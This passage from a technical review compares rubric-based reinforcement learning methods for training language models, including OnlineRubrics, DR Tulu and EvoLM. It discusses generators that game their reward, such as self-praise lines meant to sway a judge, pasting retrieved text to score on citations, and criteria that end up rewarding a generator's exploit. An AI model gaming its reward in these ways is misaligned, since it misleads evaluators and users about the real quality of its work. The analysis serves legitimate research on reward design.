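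The results for other kinds of writing vary widely. In continuing a story, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 after one round, and the next best model scored 6.8. In writing sections of Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect the judge used in training was too weak. Another possible reason is that Qwen received only a title and a heading, so it also needed facts that better criteria can't supply.

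The evidence from human judges is slight. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgments, 18 of them by authors on sections of their own papers. According to the October report, the researchers judged the stories too. In blind comparisons, the judges preferred the trained model 16 to 2 on papers and 19 to 1 on stories.

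Chance would rarely produce results that lopsided. But the judges had designed the method and may favor the kind of output it produces. They also compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so the results don't show whether readers would prefer its output to Claude's or the experts'.

### Surface marks of authorship

All these methods assume that expert and generator text differ in quality, though some of the difference is bound to reflect who wrote the text. Telling Kimi to ignore "superficial tells" may help, but its reward still depends only on the gap between expert and generator.

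Comparing experts with weaker human writers can help show whether the criteria measure quality or merely detect a human author. Criteria that only detect a human author should favor both groups equally. Li and colleagues tried this with papers in three grades of writing quality. Under their rubrics, the best human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's, the middle grade 0.95 higher and the weakest 0.37 higher. The criteria therefore track quality to some extent. The weakest papers' lead could mean that GPT-5.6 is worse at this task than a poor human writer, or that the score still partly rewards human authorship.

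The story results are more concerning. The expert passages average 17 words per sentence, while the model averaged 13 before training and 27 after. Its semicolon use rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, compared with 0.91 for the experts. It seems to have learned that longer sentences and semicolons are signs of a good author, and then overused both. The expert passages come from out-of-copyright books, so the criteria may partly reward old-fashioned prose. Matching an old book's style is part of continuing it, but the same criteria could work badly for a modern story.

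Li and colleagues corrected much of the excess with a short program that compares such features with the expert's text and lowers the reward when they differ. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and semicolons to 0.93 per 100 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the distortion had evidently had little effect on the judge's scoring. The program is useful as a limit, but it measures resemblance to the expert's text rather than the quality of the writing.

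### The experts' ceiling

A discriminator also doesn't reward the generator for surpassing the experts. Once the generator's answers are indistinguishable from the experts', D(x) is 0.5 for every answer, so every answer gets a reward of 0.69 and learning stops. In RARO, writing a better poem than the published one could even lower the generator's reward, because the critic gets its full reward only when it picks the published poem.

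A model can sometimes outperform the experts whose examples set the standard. With TRAIL, the robot lifted the block better than its human demonstrators, perhaps because it was rewarded for every moment the block was in the air and learned to lift it sooner. A model trained on written criteria could also do better than the experts, since it can keep to a section's purpose more consistently than a busy researcher does. But a score above the experts' is weak evidence of better work, as Qwen's first round of training showed.

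Experts can also share a mistake. Before the 1980s, doctors routinely gave aspirin to children with a fever. A verifier trained on their answers would have rewarded answers that recommended aspirin and classified an answer that warned against it as the work of a non-expert. Comparing a generator with its own earlier versions avoids inheriting such errors from experts, but gives up the outside evidence that one answer is better than another.

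## OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu: criteria added while the model trains

In October 2025, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published OnlineRubrics, which finds new criteria by comparing answers during training. A month later, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) described a similar method for research reports, in which the criteria writer also reads what the generator found on the web. Both methods start from a rubric and add to it, so the discovered criteria only have to cover what that rubric misses.

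### From two answers to a criterion

For each prompt, a training step of OnlineRubrics goes as follows:

1. The current generator and a control model answer the prompt. The control is either the initial model or the generator from one step earlier.
2. The criteria writer, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from either model, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
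3. A language model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the generator's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the generator.

In the published pseudocode, the list of new criteria starts empty at each step, so a criterion lasts for one update unless the criteria writer produces it again. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, instead describes a pool of criteria that keeps growing.

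In the limewater example, both answers earn all 9 of the rubric's points, although one digresses into irrelevant chemistry. The other adds that the reaction "is specific to CO2", which the rubric doesn't reward. Comparing them might produce two new criteria, say 3 points for mentioning specificity and 2 for leaving out irrelevant chemistry. The focused answer would then score 14/14 = 1.0 and the rambling one 9/14 = 0.64, and this difference gives the generator a training signal that the tied scores didn't.

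The remark is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, yet Rezaei and colleagues present the remark as a desirable quality that a fixed rubric would overlook. A criteria writer could easily make the same mistake, and training would then reward the false claim.

The method is also meant to catch reward hacking. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier report of generators that praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a judge to accept that the advice is relevant. They therefore tell the criteria writer to look for reward hacking, and they disclose that one answer comes from a trained model and the other from a baseline. They also forbid any criterion that isn't based on one of the two answers. This ties the criteria to real behavior, but comparing the answers won't reveal an omission they share, such as when neither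 answer to the fever question names the warning signs.

### What the gradient bound promises

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a short proof. They assume that the true standard is a weighted list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. If U is an answer's true score and R is its score under the current rubric, then U − R is the total weight of the missing criteria that the answer meets.

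Training on R instead of U changes the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. Proposition 1 limits the size of this error:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S × ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U and g_R are the gradients under the two scores, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. The factor S = √E[‖∇ log π‖²] measures how strongly the probabilities of the generator's answers respond to changes in its parameters, and it doesn't depend on the rubric. The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the expected gradient. The error therefore depends on how much U − R varies between answers, which can't exceed the missing weight.

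Suppose the rubric lacks two criteria, with weights of 4 and 2, so the bound is 6S. If the criteria writer finds the one with weight 4, the bound falls to 2S.

This assumes that every added criterion belongs to the true standard. If the writer also adds a spurious criterion with a weight of 5, such as the one about limewater, R contains 5 points that shouldn't be there and still lacks 2 that should. The bound is then 7S, worse than before the writer added anything. The bound is also 7S if the writer finds the right criterion but gives it a weight of 9 instead of 4, because the excess of 5 and the missing 2 add up to 7.

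Adding a correct criterion with the correct weight can still increase the actual error, because the proposition only guarantees that the upper bound on the error falls. Suppose the two missing criteria reward detail and brevity, with 4 points each, and every answer meets exactly one of them. Every answer's score is then missing the same 4 points, so the gradient is right even though the bound is 8S. If the writer adds only the criterion for detail, the bound falls to 4S, but training now wrongly favors detailed answers over brief ones.

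The proposition explains why missing criteria matter, but it gives no reason to expect that a language model will find the right ones, so experiments have to test whether it does.

### Results on prompts with human rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics for two sets of prompts. The general set has 1,500 training prompts from real users, with about 10 criteria per prompt. The expert set has 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 criteria per problem. The generator was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

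The table compares OnlineRubrics with several simpler ways to train. "Universal requirements" are a fixed list of general criteria added to every human rubric. "Single answers" means o3-mini wrote extra criteria after reading one answer at a time. The first two columns give scores on human rubrics for held-out prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, and GPQA and GSM8K measure accuracy on science and mathematics questions.

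| Training | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
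| Human + universal requirements | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human + single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

The reported gain of "up to 8%" over fixed rubrics comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 46.4 to 55.0. Much of it seems to come from longer answers, since the gain shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points once AlpacaEval adjusts for length. The gain on GPQA is at most 1.9 points, or about four questions out of 198.

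The first two columns, which show gains of about 2 points, are better evidence because people wrote those criteria and OnlineRubrics had no access to them. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of these gains could come from the trained model learning that judge's weaknesses. OnlineRubrics also did better when a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared whole answers with the initial model's. On the general prompts, OnlineRubrics had a win rate of 67.6% or 68.2%, depending on the control, compared with 62.2% for human rubrics alone. On the expert prompts, it had a win rate of 61.0% or 56.5%, compared with 51.8%.

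The two control models give similar results. In principle, the initial model should be better at exposing habits that build up slowly, because a generator from one step earlier is nearly identical to the current one. If every current answer contains self-praise, the earlier generator's answers probably do too. The initial model had a clearly higher expert win rate (61.0% against 56.5%), but the previous-step model scored slightly higher on most other measures.

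Rezaei and colleagues argue that models find criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by reading one. Their test doesn't isolate this effect, because in the single-answer version the criteria writer saw only answers from the initial model, not from the current generator. Ong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their own method, which always used the latest answers to write tests for choosing between them. Writing the tests for pairs of answers gave 77.77 on PrefEval and 59.61 on IntentQA, compared with 68.51 and 56.61 for writing them for each answer separately. These are single runs, but they support using pairs.

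### What the new criteria ask for

Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to group the new criteria by theme. Reproducibility was the most common, followed by practicality (8.3%), resistance to gaming (7.7%) and adapting plans to feedback (7.4%). One typical criterion is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues lacked this kind of restraint.

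In one OnlineRubrics example, a user wants an economical way to make a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a simple chemical. A response can earn 51 points from the human rubric and another 43 from the criteria based on comparisons with the initial model, so the criteria writer controls nearly half the total. Some of its criteria repeat human ones, such as the requirement to start from glyoxal. Others conflict, since one requires only the necessary steps while others require purification details, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up.

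The new criteria are also vaguer. The human rubric names the reactions that would form the ring, whereas a new criterion requires a pathway that is "mechanistically plausible". A judge can check for a named reaction with little knowledge of chemistry, but needs fairly good knowledge of it to decide whether a pathway is plausible.

### Criteria based on search results

DR Tulu addresses this weakness by giving the criteria writer more to read. It is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations. Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built it from Qwen3-8B. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 example sessions, then trained it further using GRPO with what they call evolving rubrics.

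For most questions, a language model writes the initial rubric from documents that a search engine returns. These criteria stay in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads eight answers from the current generator, the search results used to write them, and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones cover everything.

Shao and colleagues measured how often criteria state specific facts, such as which benchmarks a report should mention, instead of just asking it to "discuss benchmarks". Specific facts appeared in 22% of the criteria that a model wrote from memory, 56% of the initial search-based criteria, and 52% of the evolving criteria. A model with web access rated the facts in the evolving criteria as 100% correct and the facts in the criteria written from memory as 94% correct.

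### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

To stop the list from growing without limit, DR Tulu calculates the standard deviation of each added criterion's scores across the eight answers. It drops criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest. Four criteria for the fever question might compare like this:

| Criterion | Answers that match it | Standard deviation |
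|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Gives the dose for the child's weight | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Uses headings | 3 of 8 | 0.48 |
| Recommends aspirin (penalty) | 1 of 8 | 0.33 |

The rule correctly drops the warning-signs criterion from the added list, since it no longer separates the answers. But it ranks the headings criterion above the aspirin criterion, because it favors criteria that split the answers evenly, regardless of how serious a fault is. When the list is full, the rule therefore first drops criteria that catch dangerous but rare mistakes.

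The rule also discards a penalty that has worked, because the standard deviation is zero once no answer recommends aspirin. If the fault returns, the criteria writer has to detect it again, as RLAC's critic does.

A high standard deviation also does not mean that a criterion favors the better answers. Ong and colleagues tried a version of DR Tulu's method on MOSEI, the test of judging a speaker's sentiment, and found that only about 30–36% of the variation in reward separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The share was roughly the same with fixed rubrics, and 65–85% with their own method. Across their four tests, DR Tulu's method and fixed rubrics finished within a point of each other. But these tasks gave the criteria writer no web pages to learn from, so they left out much of what makes DR Tulu distinctive.

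In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for short-video scripts. Averaged over four runs, a generator trained with an adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored 70.37, while one trained with a fixed rubric for each request scored 71.98. They suspect that selecting criteria by the spread of their scores removes useful ones. Their own method replaces a criterion only if every answer fully meets it, so it keeps criteria that every answer fails. DR Tulu would drop these from its added list, even though the generator may still have the most to learn from them.

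As another remedy, *SERPO* (2026) checks both the spread and whether a criterion ranks pairs of answers in the expected order, and deletes the criterion only after it has done badly three times in a row.

### Penalties for faults seen in training

DR Tulu's criteria writer can add negative criteria, which take points away for faults such as copying. Training also rewarded accurate citations, and a generator can score well on those by pasting in the text it found instead of writing a report. A penalty for copying removes the benefit of doing this.

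Shao and colleagues observed such a penalty by training Qwen3-8B on a single prompt, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The starting rubric's only criterion was to mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which Qwen models are known to produce. The evolving criteria penalized the code, and it became less common than in a run with the starting rubric alone. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a single prompt with a deliberately minimal rubric is an easy case.

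OnlineRubrics adds no penalties, because its instructions allow only positive weights. The criteria writer has to phrase a fault as something to avoid, such as "does not recommend aspirin". GRPO reduces the effect of this restriction. Suppose two answers meet all the criteria in the six-point fever rubric, but one also recommends aspirin. A penalty of 3 gives scores of 0.5 and 1.0, while 3 points for avoiding aspirin give 0.67 and 1.0. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases.

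What the criteria writer looks for seems to matter more. Tian and colleagues told theirs to target flaws in the current scripts, good qualities that some of the scripts had, or a mixture of the two. Targeting flaws gave an average score of 75.80, compared with 73.96 for good qualities and 74.63 for the mixture. They suggest that the generator can fix a named flaw in its own way, whereas naming a quality steers it toward one kind of script. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, so the scores may be biased toward the kind of script it rates highly. In blind comparisons, though, people also preferred scripts from the flaw-based version to scripts from the version trained on fixed rubrics.

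### How much the evolving criteria add

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research, which scored 64.9. Most of that improvement doesn't seem to depend on evolving criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based rubrics, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened during training.

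DR Tulu also compared several kinds of fixed rubric, starting from an earlier version of the model that averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Letting the rubric writer search before training raised the average by about 1 point over writing from memory.

*EvoRubrics* points out that OnlineRubrics depends on a strong outside model to write its criteria. DR Tulu did almost as well with a weaker model. With Qwen3-8B as both criteria writer and judge, its average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. Qwen3-8B read only the final answers, because the search results didn't fit in its input. The result shows that the whole recipe works with a weaker model, but there was no matching run with Qwen3-8B and fixed criteria to test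 whether the new criteria helped.

A generator trained without the example sessions earned the highest training scores but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned to tailor its answers to the training judge, or that the benchmarks' rubrics reward different things from the training rubrics.

New criteria might help by making the rubric more complete or by being added at the right point in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this for another method that revises its rubric during training. Retraining from the start with the finished rubric recovered only 5.0% of the method's gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another, so most of the benefit in those runs seems to have come from the timing. For example, a penalty for copying has little effect on training until the generator starts to copy.

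### Who decides that a difference is an improvement

| | OnlineRubrics | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric | Human-written | Mostly model-written, from search results |
| Answers the criteria writer compares | Two, from the current generator and a control | Eight, all from the current generator |
| Outside information | None | Documents that the generator found |
| Life of a new criterion | One update, in the published pseudocode | Until it leaves the top five or stops separating answers |

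In both methods, the criteria writer decides which differences between answers count as improvements. Rezaei and colleagues ask it to find what makes one answer better than another, without telling it which one is better. Shao and colleagues tell it to group the answers by quality and then identify what separates the groups. It therefore ranks the answers by an unwritten standard before it writes any criteria, and the criteria describe that ranking. If it prefers long reports, it will write plausible-sounding criteria that reward length. DeepSeek-GRM's labels and RLAC's validator would at least sometimes contradict such a preference, but nothing in these two methods does so directly.

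In OnlineRubrics, the starting rubric's human criteria still count at every step, which limits the damage a bad new criterion can do. In DR Tulu, retrieved documents help the criteria writer get facts right. A criteria writer that had looked up the limewater test, for example, could have learned that sulfur dioxide also turns limewater cloudy. But looking things up can't settle whether a report needs another section.

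Comparing more answers doesn't remove the problem either. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tries to remove unnecessary criteria by comparing rubrics on synthetic pairs of answers, but a language model again decides which answer is better, and it may misjudge answers whose quality it can't check. In DR Tulu's experiment with Qwen3-8B, the generator's starting checkpoint wrote the criteria. Shao and colleagues left the next step, letting the generator write the criteria while it is being trained on them, to future work.

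## EvoLM and RACE: one model that writes both the answers and the criteria

In DR Tulu, the criteria writer stays the same while the generator learns. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, May 2026) trains a single model to write both the answers and the criteria, with no human labels, validator or stronger model to judge which criteria are good. Since training should improve the generator, EvoLM treats later answers as better than earlier ones and rewards criteria that score the later answers higher. The team is different from the one behind RL-XAR, but it includes DR Tulu's first author.

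### Two jobs in alternation

The model is Qwen3-8B, with a separate prompt for each job. The judge is Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that stays frozen. Training switches between two kinds of phase, each 50 steps long:

1. In an answer phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each question. The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 under the rubric, and GRPO trains the model as a generator.
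2. In a criteria phase, the model writes eight rubrics for a question. The judge uses each rubric to score the same preference pair, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics that put the better answer furthest ahead.

The criteria writer sees only the question and writes two to five criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The judge is deliberately small, because Li and colleagues argue that writing a specific enough rubric completes most of the evaluation in advance.

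### The reward for a rubric

A rubric earns:

reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if a program can read the rubric's criteria and weights, and 0 if not. If the judge uses a valid rubric and scores the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.6, the reward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. A valid rubric that gives both answers the same score gets 0.30, and one that reverses the two scores gets 0.16. A malformed rubric with the same gap of 0.2 gets 0.14, so a formatting error lowers the reward by as much as a 0.43 drop in the gap between the two scores.

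Li and colleagues derive this reward from a model of preferences in which an unseen rubric explains why one answer is better:

P(a⁺ beats a⁻, given the rubric) = σ(J(a⁺) − J(a⁻))

Here J is the judge's score, and σ maps the gap to a probability. A gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55, and the largest possible gap, 1, gives only 0.73. The full objective maximizes the average log of this probability, minus a penalty for moving too far from the rubrics the original model would write. In practice, the researchers replace the log-probability with the gap itself. The derivation assumes the preference is correct, so it doesn't protect against pairs in which the wrong answer is marked as better.

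### Where the pairs come from

For temporal contrast, EvoLM pairs the model's new answer to a question with one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treats the new answer as better. If the old answer to the fever question omits the warning signs and the new one names them, a rubric that includes the warning signs earns a high reward. As the generator improves, its older answers improve too, so the criteria have to capture finer differences.

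EvoLM uses pairs of answers from past and future versions of a model to train the model to write criteria. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had already paired answers this way, but used the pairs to train the generator directly.

Li and colleagues also describe two other sources of pairs:

- **Inferred question.** The model reads an answer, guesses what question it was meant for, and answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better, which should teach the criteria to check that an answer addresses the real question.
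- **Rubric-conditioned.** The model answers once with a rubric in view and once without it. The answer written with the rubric counts as better, which should favor criteria the generator can act on.

All three sources are active by default according to the paper's description of the method, but the appendix and ablations show that the main run used only temporal contrast. That run averaged 69.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for each of the other two sources and 67.8% for all three combined.

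Temporal contrast depends on later answers being better on average. An occasional mislabelled pair does little harm because random errors tend to cancel out. But if training systematically makes every answer longer, every pair favors length, whether or not the extra text helps. Li and colleagues do not report how often the later answer was better.

### Results

All the generators in the table started from Qwen3-8B and trained for 500 steps. The average covers 12 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and the coding test HumanEval+. The last column gives the accuracy of the rubrics or reward model at picking the best answer on RewardBench 2.

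| Source of the training score | Average | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Skywork-RM-V2) | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4.1's rubrics | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 36.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 | 26.2 |
| Criteria writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 | 46.0 |
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 | 46.0 |

EvoLM has the highest average, but most of its lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from HumanEval+. Without that test, EvoLM averages 67.7, GPT-4.1's rubrics 67.4, and the untrained model's own rubrics 67.0. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the 12 tests that depends on a judge's preference between open-ended answers, EvoLM scored lower than either set of untrained rubrics. This lower score matters because rubrics are most needed for open-ended answers.

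The reward model was by far the best at picking the better answer, yet it trained by far the worst generator. Li and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and argue that a static standard can't keep up with a changing generator. But GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B were static criteria writers too, and their generators scored 7 to 8 points higher than the reward model's, so something else about the reward model must account for much of the gap. Perhaps a single opaque score is easier to exploit than a new list of criteria for each question.

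The comparison also includes RLCER, from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), which likewise has one model write both answers and criteria. RLCER has a much stronger anchor because it rewards a criterion only if meeting it correlates with a correct final answer and some answers fail it. Its generator averaged 66.7%. Because RLCER needs questions with known answers, Li and colleagues trained it only on mathematics, which puts it at a disadvantage on a general set of tests.

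Training the criteria writer first and the generator afterwards gave 68.0% or 68.3%, depending on the source of pairs. EvoLM's alternation therefore added about one point, half of it from HumanEval+. That gain is hard to interpret because similar differences appear throughout the ablations with no clear pattern. As the judge grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for example, the averages were 67.9, 69.3, 66.5, 67.1, 69.0 and 67.7.

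Li and colleagues conclude from the judge results that the content of the rubric matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that a larger judge may tolerate vague criteria, so training would push less strongly toward precise ones. The scores could also reflect ordinary variation between runs. If the researchers used these benchmarks to choose their settings, the 69.3% is also slightly inflated.

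One ablation weakens the case for the published reward. A simpler version gave a rubric 1 point if the judge ranked the pair correctly and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. By the end of training, 23% of its rubrics had a valid format, compared with 99% in the main run, yet its generator averaged 69.5%. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, an earlier version of the paper, used this simpler reward and reported 70.0% with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge. Rewarding the gap without the format term gave 66.9%.

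Results with other base models weaken the case further. With OLMo-3-7B, EvoLM averaged 64.0%, while a generator trained on rubrics from the untrained model averaged 63.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43.8% and 42.2%.

### Do the criteria work for other judges?

A criteria writer trained with one judge might learn that judge's quirks. To check, Li and colleagues gave the trained model's rubrics to judges not used in training. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 62.4%, compared with 39.7% for the untrained model's rubrics. The benefit was much smaller outside the Qwen family. Accuracy rose from 40.5% to 43.9% with OLMo-3-7B and fell from 30.1% to 28.7% with Mistral-7B, although Mistral did better with the trained rubrics on a second benchmark.

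Training with five small judges at once made some criteria writers more portable. The best of these writers raised OLMo's average on JudgeBench from 40.2% to 46.2%. But the generators trained alongside these writers averaged only 66.2% to 67.7%.

EvoLM's rubrics also helped train other generators. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2% with rubrics from EvoLM's frozen criteria writer and 64.4% with GPT-4.1's, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9% and 45.7%, respectively.

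The most independent test of the criteria uses rubrics written by experts. Li and colleagues collected answers from two versions of DR Tulu, ranked them in pairs by the expert rubrics, and had the small judge rank the same pairs using rubrics from each criteria writer. On HealthBench, the rankings from EvoLM's rubrics matched the expert-rubric rankings on 58.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's rubrics and 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. On ResearchQA, the figures were 59.3%, 57.2% and 51.0%. Since EvoLM had not trained on research reports, the improvement suggests that its criteria capture something general about quality. But guessing would match about half the time, so the agreement is still weak.

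### From labels to expected values

One test question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", which leave the judge to do the mathematics. The trained model put 80% of the weight on one criterion, which requires the answer to be 144 and to follow from the given perimeter, so a small judge only has to look for the number.

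Li and colleagues found the same shift across 100 prompts:

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After EvoLM |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average length, in characters | 57 | 112 |
| Criteria that are only short labels | 21.9% | 0.3% |
| Criteria with a specific expected value | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| Criteria that check a stated constraint | 7.7% | 20.3% |

In a writing task, for example, the label "Keyword Frequency" became a requirement that each paragraph use the word "innovation" at least twice. For a question about a constant sense of dread, a general criterion about coping strategies came to include examples such as grounding techniques and professional help.

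The researchers present this as a strategy that the model discovered, because concrete criteria widen the gap between the judge's scores for different answers. But the instructions hinted strongly at it. For questions with a short checkable answer, they told the criteria writer to state that answer in the main criterion and give it a weight such as 0.8. The number 144 was already in the rubric at step 100. Training without this hint produced an average of 11.4 criteria per rubric, only 7.3% of which contained a specific value. That run probably used the simpler reward too, so the hint may not be the only difference, but training alone doesn't seem to explain the change.

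Packing more requirements into each criterion can also lead to judging errors. In one trained rubric, a single criterion carries 60% of the weight and requires three titled sections, two anecdotes, three quotes and two hypothetical scenarios. Mahmoud and colleagues found that more than a third of their judges' errors came from marking criteria of this kind as met when the answer lacked a required part.

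### When the expected value is wrong

A rubric that contains the answer is only as reliable as the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues don't test what happens when that answer is wrong, so we can only infer the danger from how the method works.

Suppose the model gets 144 as the largest area in seven of ten attempts and 576 in the other three. Its rubrics will mostly name 144, answers of 144 will usually meet the heavily weighted criterion, and training will make the model answer 144 more consistently. Because 144 is correct, this could improve accuracy without any outside information. But if the model gets 576 in seven of ten attempts, the same process makes it more consistently wrong. On the fever question, a model that usually overestimates the paracetamol dose would write the overdose into the rubric and then reward answers that recommend it.

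Temporal contrast wouldn't necessarily correct this. If later answers give the wrong dose more often than earlier ones, a rubric that names the wrong dose separates the pairs well and earns a high reward.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a similar trade-off in judges that first answer a question and then grade other answers against their own. These judges became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly and less accurate on the ones they got wrong.

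The frozen judge might refuse to apply a wrong value, but it is least likely to do so where it shares the mistake. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the reference 98.5% of the time when it was correct. They matched 49.8% of the time when it was a random wrong answer and 77.1% when it was a plausible one. When the wrong reference was what the judge itself believed, judges followed it about as reliably as a correct one. EvoLM's judge and criteria writer come from the same Qwen3 family, so they may well share many false beliefs. (Lee and colleagues tested reference answers, not rubrics.)

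A correct rubric can also lead a judge to reject a valid answer by requiring too much. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) includes a problem about finding pairs of numbers whose product is 14. A rubric from the untrained Qwen3-8B requires (1, 14), (2, 7), (7, 2) and (14, 1), although the last two only reverse the others. A judge applying it literally would fail a correct solution that lists each pair once. In the same paper, poor rubrics lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3-8B judge from 61.0% to 49.3%.

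A rubric that states the final value restricts solutions less than one that states the method. Under EvoLM's rectangle rubric, a solution that reaches 144 by an unusual method still earns at least 0.8 if the judge applies the rubric correctly. The risk of marking down a good answer is greater when many answers are acceptable. If a rubric gives examples of coping strategies, a small judge may treat them as requirements and penalize equally good advice.

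### Could temporal contrast reward a new trick?

Suppose the generator learns to praise its own answers because the judge gives such answers higher scores. Its current answers contain the praise, and those from 50 steps ago don't. Temporal contrast labels the current answers as better, so it rewards criteria that favor self-praise.

A rubric might favor "a confident, authoritative answer". If the judge scores the new answer 0.9 and the old one 0.5, the rubric's reward is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. A rubric that penalizes self-praise and gives the new answer 0.5 and the old one 0.7 gets a reward of 0.16. Training would favor the rubric that the generator is exploiting over the one that could stop the exploitation. OnlineRubrics compares similar pairs but tells the criteria writer to look for reward hacking, whereas EvoLM assumes that the new answer is better.

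Li and colleagues don't test this either, but parts of the design should limit the problem. The criteria writer doesn't receive the answers, so it can't write a criterion around a trick that appears in only one of them. It could still learn to favor tricks that work on many questions, such as self-praise or greater length. The 100-step limit also means that once both answers in every pair contain an old trick, the label no longer favors it. But the criteria may already reward the trick by then, and the pairs don't train the writer to penalize it.

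EvoLM's benchmark scores don't suggest that the generator came to rely on tricks such as self-praise. But self-praise would hardly affect the mathematics and coding scores, and the paper doesn't include human ratings of the trained generator's open-ended answers.

### Identical scores in a rerun

In October 2026, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reported a rerun of EvoLM by researchers at Peking University and Baidu. They kept the 50-step phases and tested the model on the same 100 prompts at five points:

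| Step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

In more than a quarter of groups, the generator could learn nothing from the rubric, even though the criteria writer was training to separate answers. The average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000.

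The late jump to 44% is weaker evidence than the steady level before it, since it comes from one checkpoint and 100 prompts. It can't explain the flat benchmark scores either, because the share of identical scores was still 29% at step 800. The rerun also differs from the original run, whose final rubrics had a valid format 99% of the time and criteria nearly twice as long.

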